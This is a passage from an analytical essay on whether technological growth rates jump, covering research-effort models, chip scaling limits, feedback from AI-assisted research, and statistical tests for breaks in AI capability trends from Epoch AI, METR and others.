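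If growth comes in separate eras, the estimated chance of another jump depends on whether one counts years or doublings of output. Two transitions in the 12,000 years since 10,000 BC suggest a chance of less than 1% in any half-century. But output has doubled about 26 times since two million BC, or 13 doublings per transition. At the recent pace, a half-century contains 2.6 doublings, which makes the chance nearly one in five. Christiano prefers to count doublings because he thinks growth rates change sooner when the economy is already growing faster, but two transitions are too few to show whether he is right.

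Because growth has jumped twice before, Garfinkel thinks it will more likely than not jump again at some point, although he sees less reason to expect explosive growth than Kremer's model would give. Ruling out another jump requires a positive argument, for example that the industrial revolution removed the last important barrier to growth or that few transformative inventions remain. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes the view that forecasters who trust none of these models should assign some probability to another acceleration, because they know that growth has sped up greatly in the past but not why.

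## What could make the rate jump

Economists' standard equation for how research improves technology shows which changes in research would make a growth rate jump, and how long each jump would last. It doesn't explain why the industrial revolution happened when it did.

### Research effort and rising difficulty

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity. As Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain, others have since applied it to particular technologies such as computer hardware. It can be written as

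g = a S^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of the technology, g is its growth rate, S is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when effort increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is above 0, every advance makes the next 1% improvement harder.

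Suppose research effort grows at a steady rate n. The extra effort raises g by a proportion λn each year, while rising difficulty lowers it by a proportion βg. The two cancel when

g = λn / β

If g is below this value, it rises, and if g is above this value, it falls. Steady exponential progress therefore requires research effort to grow exponentially too.

Chips fit this description well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping up the doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over about 43 years, that increase makes n about 0.068. Doubling every two years makes g about 0.34, so if λ is 1, β is about 0.2.

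With these values, the steady exponential growth of Moore's law depended on a rapidly growing research workforce. If the industry had kept its effort at the level of the early 1970s, g would have fallen gradually, without a jump, from 0.34 to 0.20 after ten years and to 0.09 after 43. Density would have risen about 900-fold over the whole period instead of about two million-fold.

### Doubling the effort

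If research effort S doubles overnight and then keeps growing at its old rate, the growth rate g is immediately multiplied by 2^λ. For chips, this raises g from 0.34 to 0.68. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas faster, so g drifts back towards 0.34. The table shows this case and one in which S returns to its old path after ten years.

| Years after the doubling | Growth rate if the extra effort lasts | Level compared with the old path | Growth rate if the extra effort stops after ten years | Level compared with the old path |
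|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 3.5 times | 0.53 | 3.5 times |
| 10 | 0.46 | 7.4 times | 0.23 (after the cut) | 7.4 times |
| 20 | 0.39 | 16 times | 0.27 | 3.1 times |
| 40 | 0.35 | 27 times | 0.32 | 1.4 times |
| Eventually | 0.34 | 32 times | 0.34 | 1 |

A lasting doubling of research effort makes the growth rate jump and then slowly fall back. The technology ends up ahead of where it would otherwise have been by a factor of 2^(λ/β), which here is 2^5, or 32. Chips normally improve 32-fold in about ten years, which is also how long the industry's research effort normally takes to double, so the sudden doubling only moves the whole schedule forward by a decade.

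If the extra effort stops, the growth rate g halves from 0.46 to 0.23. This is well below normal because the industry is back to its usual number of researchers but now faces the harder problems of a more advanced technology. The technology's level then slowly loses its whole lead over where it would have been without the surge. Rearranging the equation shows that A^β rises by aβS^λ each year, so a surge adds a fixed amount to A^β, which becomes trivial compared with what a growing workforce adds in later decades.

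How quickly a spike fades depends on λn. If research effort grew by only 2% a year, the rate would still be about 70% above normal ten years after a doubling, compared with 34% for chips. A forecaster could easily mistake such a slow fade for a lasting rate step.

These results depend on the exponents, which are hard to estimate. When effort and technology both grow steadily, we can estimate the ratio λ/β from the data (it is the growth rate of the technology divided by that of the effort), but not λ and β separately. If λ were 0.5 and β 0.1, chips would have the same steady rate and the same 32-fold final gain, but g would rise only to 0.48 and then fall more slowly.

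The ratio also depends on whom you count as a researcher. If the effort relevant to chips grew only half as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate, the ratio would be 10, and doubling the effort would eventually raise density 1,024-fold. Erdil and colleagues note that critics have questioned the choice of inputs for this reason, especially for Moore's law. When they refitted the figures for the whole American economy, they couldn't rule out that λ is 0, which would mean the measured number of researchers has no effect on productivity.

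The figures for the American economy, if one accepts them, suggest that sudden jumps matter much less there than they do for chips. Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3.1 with λ set to 1, so doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise productivity by only 25%. Software may lie in between. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, Erdil and colleagues found fairly good evidence that more testing speeds up progress, with λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. Doubling the testing would at first raise the growth rate of the program's efficiency by 31%, and would eventually raise the efficiency itself by 77%.

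### When a higher rate lasts

If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and g is aS^λ. Doubling the effort then raises the growth rate for as long as the effort stays doubled. If λ is also 1, this is Kurzweil's equation g = cN, where N is spending on computing. But chip density doesn't fit β = 0, because its growth rate stayed about the same while the number of researchers rose 18-fold.

The other possibility is a lasting change in n. If chip research began to grow twice as fast, the steady rate would double from 0.34 to 0.68. The actual rate would rise slowly towards that level, reaching about 0.54 after ten years and 0.64 after twenty. On a logarithmic plot, the change would look like a gentle curve.

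When β is above 0, a single change in research effort can have an abrupt or a lasting effect on g, but not both. For g to double at once and stay doubled, research effort would have to double overnight and then keep growing twice as fast as before. A one-off political decision could double the effort, but the budget would then have to keep growing at the faster rate, which few governments or companies could sustain for long.

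### Funding surges

The first spike in *On the Death of Moore's Law* is the moon programme, which was a temporary surge in spending. NASA's yearly spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, then fell to about $3.3 billion by 1974, a drop that is even larger after adjusting for inflation. From the equation, we would expect a spike followed by a low point.

As with the pyramids, the payload record for large rockets rose sharply within a few years and then stood still. The Saturn V, which first flew in 1967, could lift well over 100 tonnes into low orbit. It last flew in 1973, and no rocket matched it for the next fifty years.

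Niazi, however, makes the much broader claim that nearly every technology benefited. Chips are a good place to look for the benefits, because the spacecraft's guidance computer led to one of the first large orders for integrated circuits. Moore's component counts up to 1975 show no obvious spike while NASA's budget was multiplying and no dip when it shrank. This doesn't prove that the programme had no effect, because integrated circuits were so new in 1961 that there is hardly any earlier trend to compare with. NASA's orders may have helped to set the rapid rate that the industry then sustained by selling to other customers.

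We can at least estimate how large the effect on the whole economy could have been. The extra $5 billion a year was roughly a third of what the United States spent on all research and development in 1961. If all of it counted as additional research, which is a generous assumption, then with λ at 1, productivity growth would have risen by a third, from about 1.4% a year to 1.9%. With β at 3.1, even permanent funding at that level would eventually have made productivity only about 10% higher. An extra half a percentage point of growth is worthwhile, but it would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity, and it should have faded after the cuts.

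The calculation leaves out some of what a crash programme can do, such as trying an approach that nobody else would fund. Any such effects of Apollo would belong under new methods rather than extra effort.

### New methods

A new method can raise the level of a technology directly. In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge chess positions, and the program's efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues had to use a model that allows for sudden jumps to fit the data. They also report that fitting the model only to the years before the neural network would have produced a distribution of changes close to an ordinary bell curve, with little sign that a jump this large was possible. Niazi is right here that there was no sign of the jump in the earlier trend.

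But Stockfish is mainly an example of a level jump. To change the growth rate, a method also has to make later research more productive. In the equation, a better research tool raises a. A single increase in a, however large, raises the growth rate only temporarily. If a doubles, the growth rate doubles and then fades, and the level ends up 2^(1/β) times as high as it would otherwise have been. Doubling S has the same effect when λ is 1.

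A method can have a lasting effect if it changes the exponents. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) works this out for AI that makes research depend more on capital, such as computers, and less on labour. Let p be the exponent on capital and q the exponent on labour. The steady growth rate is then

g = n(p + q) / (β − p)

where n is now the growth rate of the labour force. Capital appears in the denominator because it feeds back. Better technology raises output, some of the output pays for more computers, and these speed up research.

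For example, let β be 0.8, and suppose that AI raises p from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowers q from 0.4 to 0.2. The exponents still add up to 0.5, so research has the same overall returns to its inputs. But the steady growth rate rises from 0.71n to 1.0n, an increase of 40% that lasts as long as the labour force keeps growing. The rate rises because an economy can accumulate computers as it grows, but not people. Even here, g takes time to reach its new value.

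### Physical limits

In the equation, progress gets ever more difficult but never becomes impossible. The equation therefore can't describe the sudden halt in processor clock speeds, which has to be described with physics.

In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. Suppose each new generation reduces the transistor's dimensions and voltage by 30%. The power a transistor uses is proportional to the product of its capacitance (the charge needed per volt to switch it), the square of the voltage and the number of switches per second. Capacitance falls to 0.7 of its old value and the squared voltage to 0.49, while the smaller transistor can switch about 1.43 times as often, so it uses 0.49 times as much power. Its area also falls to 0.49 of its old value, so each square millimetre of the chip produces the same heat as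 before, even though the chip runs 43% faster.

Voltage was the weak point because a transistor that stays fast at a lower supply voltage must also switch on at a lower voltage, and then it never switches off completely. At room temperature, lowering that threshold by roughly 60 to 100 millivolts increases the leakage current tenfold. Such a transistor can't do better than about 60 millivolts, and that limit depends on temperature, not size, so making transistors smaller couldn't solve the problem.

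By the mid-2000s, leakage was using a large share of a chip's power, and supply voltages had stopped falling at around one volt. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or 1. At full speed, each transistor would have used as much power as before in half the area, doubling the heat per square millimetre with every generation, so manufacturers held the clock speed down.

The slowdown was sharp because leakage grew exponentially as the voltage came down in regular steps. Leakage was too small to matter for decades, and then two or three more steps made it a major problem. A forecaster could not have predicted this from past clock speeds, but the physics of leakage was well known. The date was harder to predict. Intel had designed its Pentium 4 line with speeds of up to 10 gigahertz in mind, but it cancelled the planned successor in 2004.

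More research can end a low point in growth caused by a budget cut, but it may not end one caused by a physical limit. Research on chips kept growing after 2004 without returning clock speed to its old growth rate.

### Tools that improve toolmaking

Niazi's other proposed cause is feedback from better tools. To include it, suppose that effective research effort rises with the level of the technology, so that S is proportional to A^φ. The number of researchers is fixed, but each gets more done with better tools. The growth rate is then proportional to

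A^(λφ − β)

If λφ is less than β, rising difficulty outweighs better tools and growth slows. If λφ equals β, growth is exponential. If λφ is greater than β, better tools more than make up for harder problems, and growth accelerates without more people. This last condition is equivalent to (λ/β) × φ > 1.

Engineers have designed chips with the help of computers for decades, so this feedback is real. But Bloom and colleagues counted researchers who already had this help, and the industry still needed 18 times as many of them to keep chips improving at the same rate. Better tools have only slowed the rise in the difficulty of improving chips.

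Feedback below the threshold still raises the growth rate. Let F = (λ/β) × φ be the strength of the feedback. If the number of researchers keeps growing at rate n, the steady growth rate is (λn/β) / (1 − F). If a new kind of tool raised F from 0 to 0.5, the growth rate would again rise gradually, and it would settle at twice its old level.

### The strength of the feedback in AI

AI research is the most obvious place for F to exceed 1, because AI systems now write much of the code for their successors. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers and computer chips. They point out that automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the AI improved.

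Their condition is the same as the one above, with φ split into two parts. Research improves algorithmic efficiency, meaning that developers need less computation to train a model of a given ability. Greater efficiency produces more capable models, and more capable models contribute more to research. The product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

1. The return to research, λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return about 1.
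2. The gain in capability from greater efficiency. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. An increase in efficiency of about 15% adds one point, which gives a value of 6.5.
3. The gain in research effort from greater capability.

Nobody has measured the third number well, so they calculate the minimum that would let the loop sustain itself, which is 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that is one point better would have to make research at least 15% more productive, because the 15% improvement in algorithms that produced the extra point also made further progress about 15% harder.

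To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive with another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The 9% figure is probably too high, because the fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate and writing code faster speeds up only part of research. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

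At 9%, F would be about 0.56, which in the simple model would more than double the steady growth rate. Feedback could therefore make AI progress considerably faster without becoming self-sustaining.

The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%, because it depends on the return to research, which has several estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses 1.25 for software, based on earlier work by Erdil and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that overall algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. The table shows what each estimate would imply if the other numbers stayed the same.

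| Basis for the return to research | Return | Gain in research needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 19% |
| Efficiency and effort both tripling each year (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| Software in general (*GATE*) | 1.25 | 12% |
| Efficiency growing tenfold a year, effort tripling | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, 9% would exceed the threshold. That row may well be too optimistic, because research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. Still, the conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends on which published estimate one uses.

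The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. If the whole fourfold improvement had come from the latest eight of the 16 points, the gain would be about 19% per point, enough to pass the 15% threshold. METR (2026), where two of the paper's authors work, calls the calibration "very loose" in a note on the paper and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

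Passing the threshold alone would not make the growth rate jump. Suppose λ and β are both 1, F is 1.2, and researchers and chips stop increasing while efficiency is tripling every year. The growth rate would then take a little over two years to double. That is very fast by historical standards, but the increase would still be continuous. A sudden jump would require F to rise suddenly, perhaps because a new model could do a part of research that earlier ones couldn't.

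### Growth spurts

AI could also give a short burst of progress and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which is a rate spike in the terms used here. They think such spurts are likely because AI will be much better at some parts of research than at others.

Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, total computation falls from 100 units to 55, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the process needed no computation at all, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would be rapid for a while, then slow to the pace at which people could improve the other process. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can at most become twice as fast.

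So far, AI agents seem to have found mostly the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that reaches only the low branches gives the harvest a quick boost and then has little left to pick. The gains continue only if each new robot can reach higher than the last.

METR has tried to measure this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, people had made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of work. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced version, and their contributions were small. The test was hard because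 people had already found most of the easy gains.

Computing power could also limit a spurt. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have mostly helped the largest training runs. In the extreme case, an improved algorithm brings no benefit until developers have enough chips to use it. A sudden leap in algorithms would then raise capability only gradually, as fast as companies could build data centres.

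A jump may also show up in some measures and not others. AI can most easily improve at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming, mathematics and making algorithms more efficient. These skills also contribute to AI research, so progress in them could accelerate while AI kept improving at its old pace on work that is harder to check. The growth rate would then rise sharply on a coding benchmark but hardly at all in economic output.

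## Telling a changed rate from noise: the case of AI progress

On several measures, AI began to improve faster in 2024. The growth rate may have jumped, but growth is uneven even when the underlying rate is constant, so one or two good years can look like a new trend. Statisticians have a standard test for telling a changed rate from noise, but it needs more data than one might expect, and most measures of AI progress go back only a few years.

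### Testing for a break

Statisticians call a date at which a growth rate changes a structural break. The classic test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, starts from a date chosen in advance. It fits one straight line to the logarithms of the whole record, then separate lines to the years before and after that date. Two lines always fit at least as closely as one, so the test computes an F-statistic, which compares the improvement in fit with the remaining error. A large F means that chance would rarely produce so big an improvement.

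Pierre Perron made such breaks prominent in economics with *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1989). He argued that most American economic series had followed steady trends interrupted once, by either the crash of 1929 or the oil shock of 1973, and he treated these dates as given. Lawrence Christiano objected in *Searching for a Break in GNP* (1992) that economists choose such dates after looking at the data, while the usual significance levels assume they don't. When he accounted for this, the evidence for a break in American output was too weak to reject a constant trend.

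A test at one arbitrary date has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Trying twenty dates and reporting the strongest result makes a false alarm much more likely, though less so than twenty independent tests would, because neighbouring dates split the data in nearly the same way. Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how far to raise the threshold to account for this. For a change in a single parameter, with a search over the middle 70% of a long record, the threshold rises from about 3.8 to about 8.7. The square roots of these thresholds give the required difference between the two growth rates in standard errors, which is about three instead of the usual two.

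### How many years it takes

Suppose the yearly log changes scatter independently around their average with a standard deviation of K, the volatility. The average over n years then has a standard error of K/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of K√(2/n). If the growth rate changes by D, the difference reaches two standard errors when

n = 8K²/D²

with n years needed on each side of a known date. Farmer and Lafond, who study records of technology costs, put K at 0.15 for solar modules, whose cost falls at a rate constant of about 0.10 a year. If that rate doubled to 0.20, it would take 18 years of data before the change and 18 after it to reach two standard errors. By then, modules would cost about a sixth of what the old trend implied. Transistor prices are more volatile, with a K of 0.24, but they have fallen at about 0.50 a year, so a halving of the rate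 is a much larger change and takes only about 7 years.

Even these figures are optimistic. With exactly n years on each side, the measured difference falls short of two standard errors about half the time. If the date of the change is unknown and the threshold rises to three standard errors, the 18 years needed become about 39, and the 7 become about 16. A spike in the growth rate shorter than that can end before anyone has good statistical evidence of it.

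The formula assumes that shocks are permanent, so that a technology never makes up for a bad year. The estimated slope between two dates then depends only on the first and last values. But if shocks are temporary and the technology returns to a fixed line, every point helps locate that line. With yearly deviations of size K from the line, n³ is about 96K²/D². Under this assumption, the solar example would need only 6 years of data on each side instead of 18.

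### A break in April 2024

AI progress is hard to track over many years because models soon get nearly full marks on any given test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It puts each model's capability and each test's difficulty on the same scale, and assumes that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took tests in common with them. Epoch AI, the research institute where three of the five researchers work, publishes a rescaled version of the capability estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

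The scale has no natural unit, but it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The scale's slope over time therefore behaves much like a rate constant. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected line segments to the best models' scores, using a computer to find the best place for the break. The best fit put it in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 a year before and 0.689 after. By their conversion, the time horizon doubled every 6.4 months before the break and every 3.3 months after it.

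The second slope is 1.95 times the first, just under the factor of two they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration. They tested their method on simulated scores. When progress suddenly doubled in speed, the method usually detected the change within two or three months if every model sped up and the noise was moderate. When there was no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record.

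The method's loose threshold lets it detect a change quickly but also causes frequent false alarms. Suppose the method always catches a real doubling of the rate. If a forecaster initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the rate has doubled, an alarm should raise that to only about 23%. If the forecaster starts at 50%, it should rise to about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, and they don't treat its result as conclusive.

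Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) argue in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* that AI develops through long pauses and sudden leaps, and they cite the April 2024 break as "statistically significant" support. But Ho and colleagues reported no significance test for the break, and a doubling of an already fast rate is little evidence of long pauses.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeats the analysis on the index itself, using 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released about fourteen months later, scores 150. When Epoch resampled the data, the 90% interval for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old ran from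 1.3 to 3.1.

Epoch also compared this fit with a single straight line, using the same kind of score that Burg and Ausubel used for chips. The scores imply that adding the bend reduces the squared error by about 42%, which gives an F-statistic of about 10. For a sample this small, the usual threshold is about 4.6 if the date of the bend is fixed in advance. Choosing the date from the data roughly doubles that threshold, so the result is close to it. The calculation also treats the 17 errors as independent, though each point is a record and so can't be lower than the one before.

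The data-needs formula gives a more pessimistic result. The successive records between September 2024 and June 2026 imply a K of roughly 4.6 index points. At that K, detecting a change of 7 points a year would take a little over three years of data on each side of the break, and Epoch had about two. This K is probably too high, because some of the variation is measurement error that doesn't carry over to the next model. Gains larger than the trend have often been followed by smaller ones, as one would expect if some scores were slightly too high. The truth probably lies between the two calculations, which makes the break believable but far from certain.

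### The slow year before it

Most commentary on a break in the growth rate has concentrated on the faster period, but Epoch AI's published scores allow a closer look at the periods both before and after the break. The first row of the table uses the edition of the index that Epoch AI extended back to 2021, and the other rows use the index as of summer 2026.

| Period | Record at the start and end | Points gained per year |
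|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to March 2023 | GLaM, 109; GPT-4, 126 | 13 |
| March 2023 to April 2024 | GPT-4, 126; GPT-4 Turbo, 128 | 1 |
| April to December 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, 128; o1, 143 | 22 |
| December 2024 to December 2025 | o1, 143; GPT-5.2 Pro, 155 | 13 |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155; Claude Fable 5, 162 | 15 |

Progress almost stopped for a year after GPT-4, then surged, and has since run at about the same rate as before the pause. On these numbers, the slow year could be the unusual period, with April 2024 marking its end. The early scores are too rough to establish this, since few of today's tests existed then. Epoch gives GLaM, a 2021 Google model, a score interval of 89 to 116. But these early scores are also part of the evidence for a slow rate before 2024, so the case for a speed-up depends on them too.

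Reasoning models are an obvious candidate for the cause of the late-2024 surge. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. The fitted break comes five months before their release, but the method can explain the gap, because Epoch's two line segments have to meet and so can't show a jump in level.

Suppose ordinary models gain 6 points a year, reasoning models gain 14, and the new line starts 4 points above the old one in September 2024. Extended backwards, the new line meets the old one 4/(14 − 6), or half a year, earlier, in March 2024. These numbers are close to the real ones. By Epoch AI's estimate, the record has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, and o1-mini came out about 4 points ahead of the best ordinary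 model of that month. A jump in September can therefore show up as a break in April.

Reasoning models don't account for all of the acceleration. The 6 points a year for ordinary models is an average over two very different periods. Their record rose by about 1 point a year from GPT-4 to April 2024, then by about 11 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Some of that faster improvement may have come indirectly from reasoning models, because developers can train one model on the output of another.

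### Time horizons

METR's time horizons seem to give independent support. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported that horizons had doubled every 131 days on data since 2023, and every 89 days on data since 2024. These are rate constants of 1.9 and 2.8 a year. Because the longer period includes the shorter one, the rate in 2023 must have been lower than 1.9. But comparing two starting dates does not test for a break, and 2024 was chosen after people had noticed the acceleration. When Epoch AI searched METR's data for a break, it found one in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40% rather than 90%.

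How METR builds the measure also affects the trend. Version 1.1 added tasks and changed the estimates for models that METR had already tested. The estimate for GPT-4 went from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that for GPT-5 from 137 to 214. These changes shortened the doubling time calculated between the two models from 6.2 months to 4.9. Revising the test alone therefore raised the measured number of doublings per year by about a quarter, which is more than half the speed-up that Epoch found.

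In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The correction has little effect on the growth rate. If the error had grown steadily from zero at the start of 2024 to 20% two years later, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 93.

More seriously, METR is running out of hard tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, it warned that its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. The uncertainty was already large. In the earlier version of the data, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4.8 hours, with an interval from under two hours to more than twenty. Since each doubling takes only a few months, an error of that size could hide a year's progress or make it appear when it hadn't happened. So we can tell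 from time horizons that growth was fast up to early 2026, but not whether the growth rate has changed since.

The agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than it appears. Both rely heavily on programming and on problems with clear answers, and developers train their models with such tests in mind. If progress sped up only on work of that kind, both measures would still show it.

### Jump, curve or plateau

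A line with a bend can easily fit better than a straight line, so comparing it with smooth curves is a better test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) makes this comparison. Epoch used eight models, including a single straight line, a line with one bend, several smoothly accelerating curves and a hyperbola, and fitted them to each of four measures. It fitted each model to the early data, checked it against later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This penalises a model that fits the past well only because it is flexible.

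A single straight line fit worse than the alternatives on the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit overall used separate lines for reasoning and ordinary models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast, so both the level and the rate jumped. However, several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. In an earlier summary of its benchmark paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch cautioned that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single break.

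The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, with no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch attributes this to developers not having focused their recent training on such conditions. It also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

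Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, go further and argue that the data fit a slowdown. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per year starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential.

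The comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes. An estimate for GPT-4 could be off by a factor of two and still miss by only a few minutes, while a 20% error for one of the latest models amounts to half an hour. The curve that best fits the last few points therefore wins. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, so errors of the same proportion counted equally.

Later results also contradict the simple S-curve. Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. If that point was around June 2025, when new models had horizons of about 100 minutes, the ceiling would be about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes in METR's original estimate. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

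The paper also models AI ability as the product of a base model's ability and a factor for reasoning, each following its own S-curve. While one levels off, the other can keep the product growing, much as successive technologies do in Kurzweil's account. In the fit, the base part passed its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning part was due to pass its own in June 2026. Unless a new source of growth appears, the product then flattens.

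This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so results before then can't show which is right, though they suggest both were too low. Doubling every seven months from about 160 minutes in November 2025 gives less than six hours by July, half of what Opus 4.6 had reached in February. METR's measure has no reliable readings after July. Epoch's index rose again in September, when GPT-6 Astra reached 167, close to the trend of 14 points a year. But that is only one AI model, and reasoning could still plateau later than the fit implies. Ge and colleagues offer their growth model as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, not as a refutation of it.

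### A possible second break

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a newer study, reports a much sharper break, in December 2025. It tested how well AI models design experiments. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, the model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. The model could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the models were compared with the best of them.

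Jaffe and Sherburn scored the models in two ways. The compute multiplier measures how quickly a model gets results. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. The performance multiplier compares the quality of the final results and ignores the time.

They tested for a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side, and took the date with the largest F-statistic. They then repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series without a break, to account for having chosen the date by searching, as Christiano and Andrews recommended. The table shows the results.

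| Measure | Largest F | Chance of so large an F without a break | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 26.5 | Less than 0.1% | 14 months before 11 December 2025, 3 months after |
| Performance multiplier | 7.2 | 12% | 14.6 months throughout |

If the break in the compute multiplier is real, its rate constant rose from about 0.6 a year to 2.8, a far larger change than the doubling of 2024. The date of the break is less certain than it looks in the table. The estimated date coincides with the release of GPT-5.2, but when Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs, the break fell there in only 48% of the samples. In most of the others, it fell at a model released around the same time. The break itself was more robust, remaining significant in at least 91% of samples under nearly every variation they tried, and in 82% when they left out the two newest models.

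Both measures describe the same runs, but only one shows a break, probably because results improve more and more slowly as a run goes on. Suppose the expert reaches 95% of the final score after 20 hours and spends another 20 on the last 5%. A model that gets to 95% in 40 hours has a compute multiplier of 0.5. A slightly better model that reaches the expert's full score in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1, so a small gain in score doubles the multiplier.

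The published scores fit this explanation. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the quality of the results rose 3.2-fold and the compute multiplier rose about 9-fold. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 5.5, quality rose only 1.6-fold, but the multiplier rose another 8-fold. Quality improved about as steadily as before, but each gain was worth more computing time once the models got close to the experts.

This doesn't make the break unreal, because a laboratory short of computer chips cares about how much computing a good researcher saves. But the break is a change in how one measure translates into another, and the acceleration could fade as models move well past the experts' level. The trend before the break is also uncertain, because only six of the 17 fitted models came out before GPT-5.2. The estimated doubling time for that earlier trend is 14 months, with an interval from 6.6 to 54 months.

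Forecasts of superhuman AI depend heavily on whether the new rate lasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new rate into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast of AI progress, the median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it extends less than ten months of fast growth and assumes that large-scale research will speed up as much as small tasks on a single chip.

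Globaia, a website that summarises AI developments, reports that METR assessed research at Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that progress there had about doubled in speed. METR apparently added that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. The estimate is worth following up, but nobody outside the company can yet test it against a series of data.

### An earlier fast stretch

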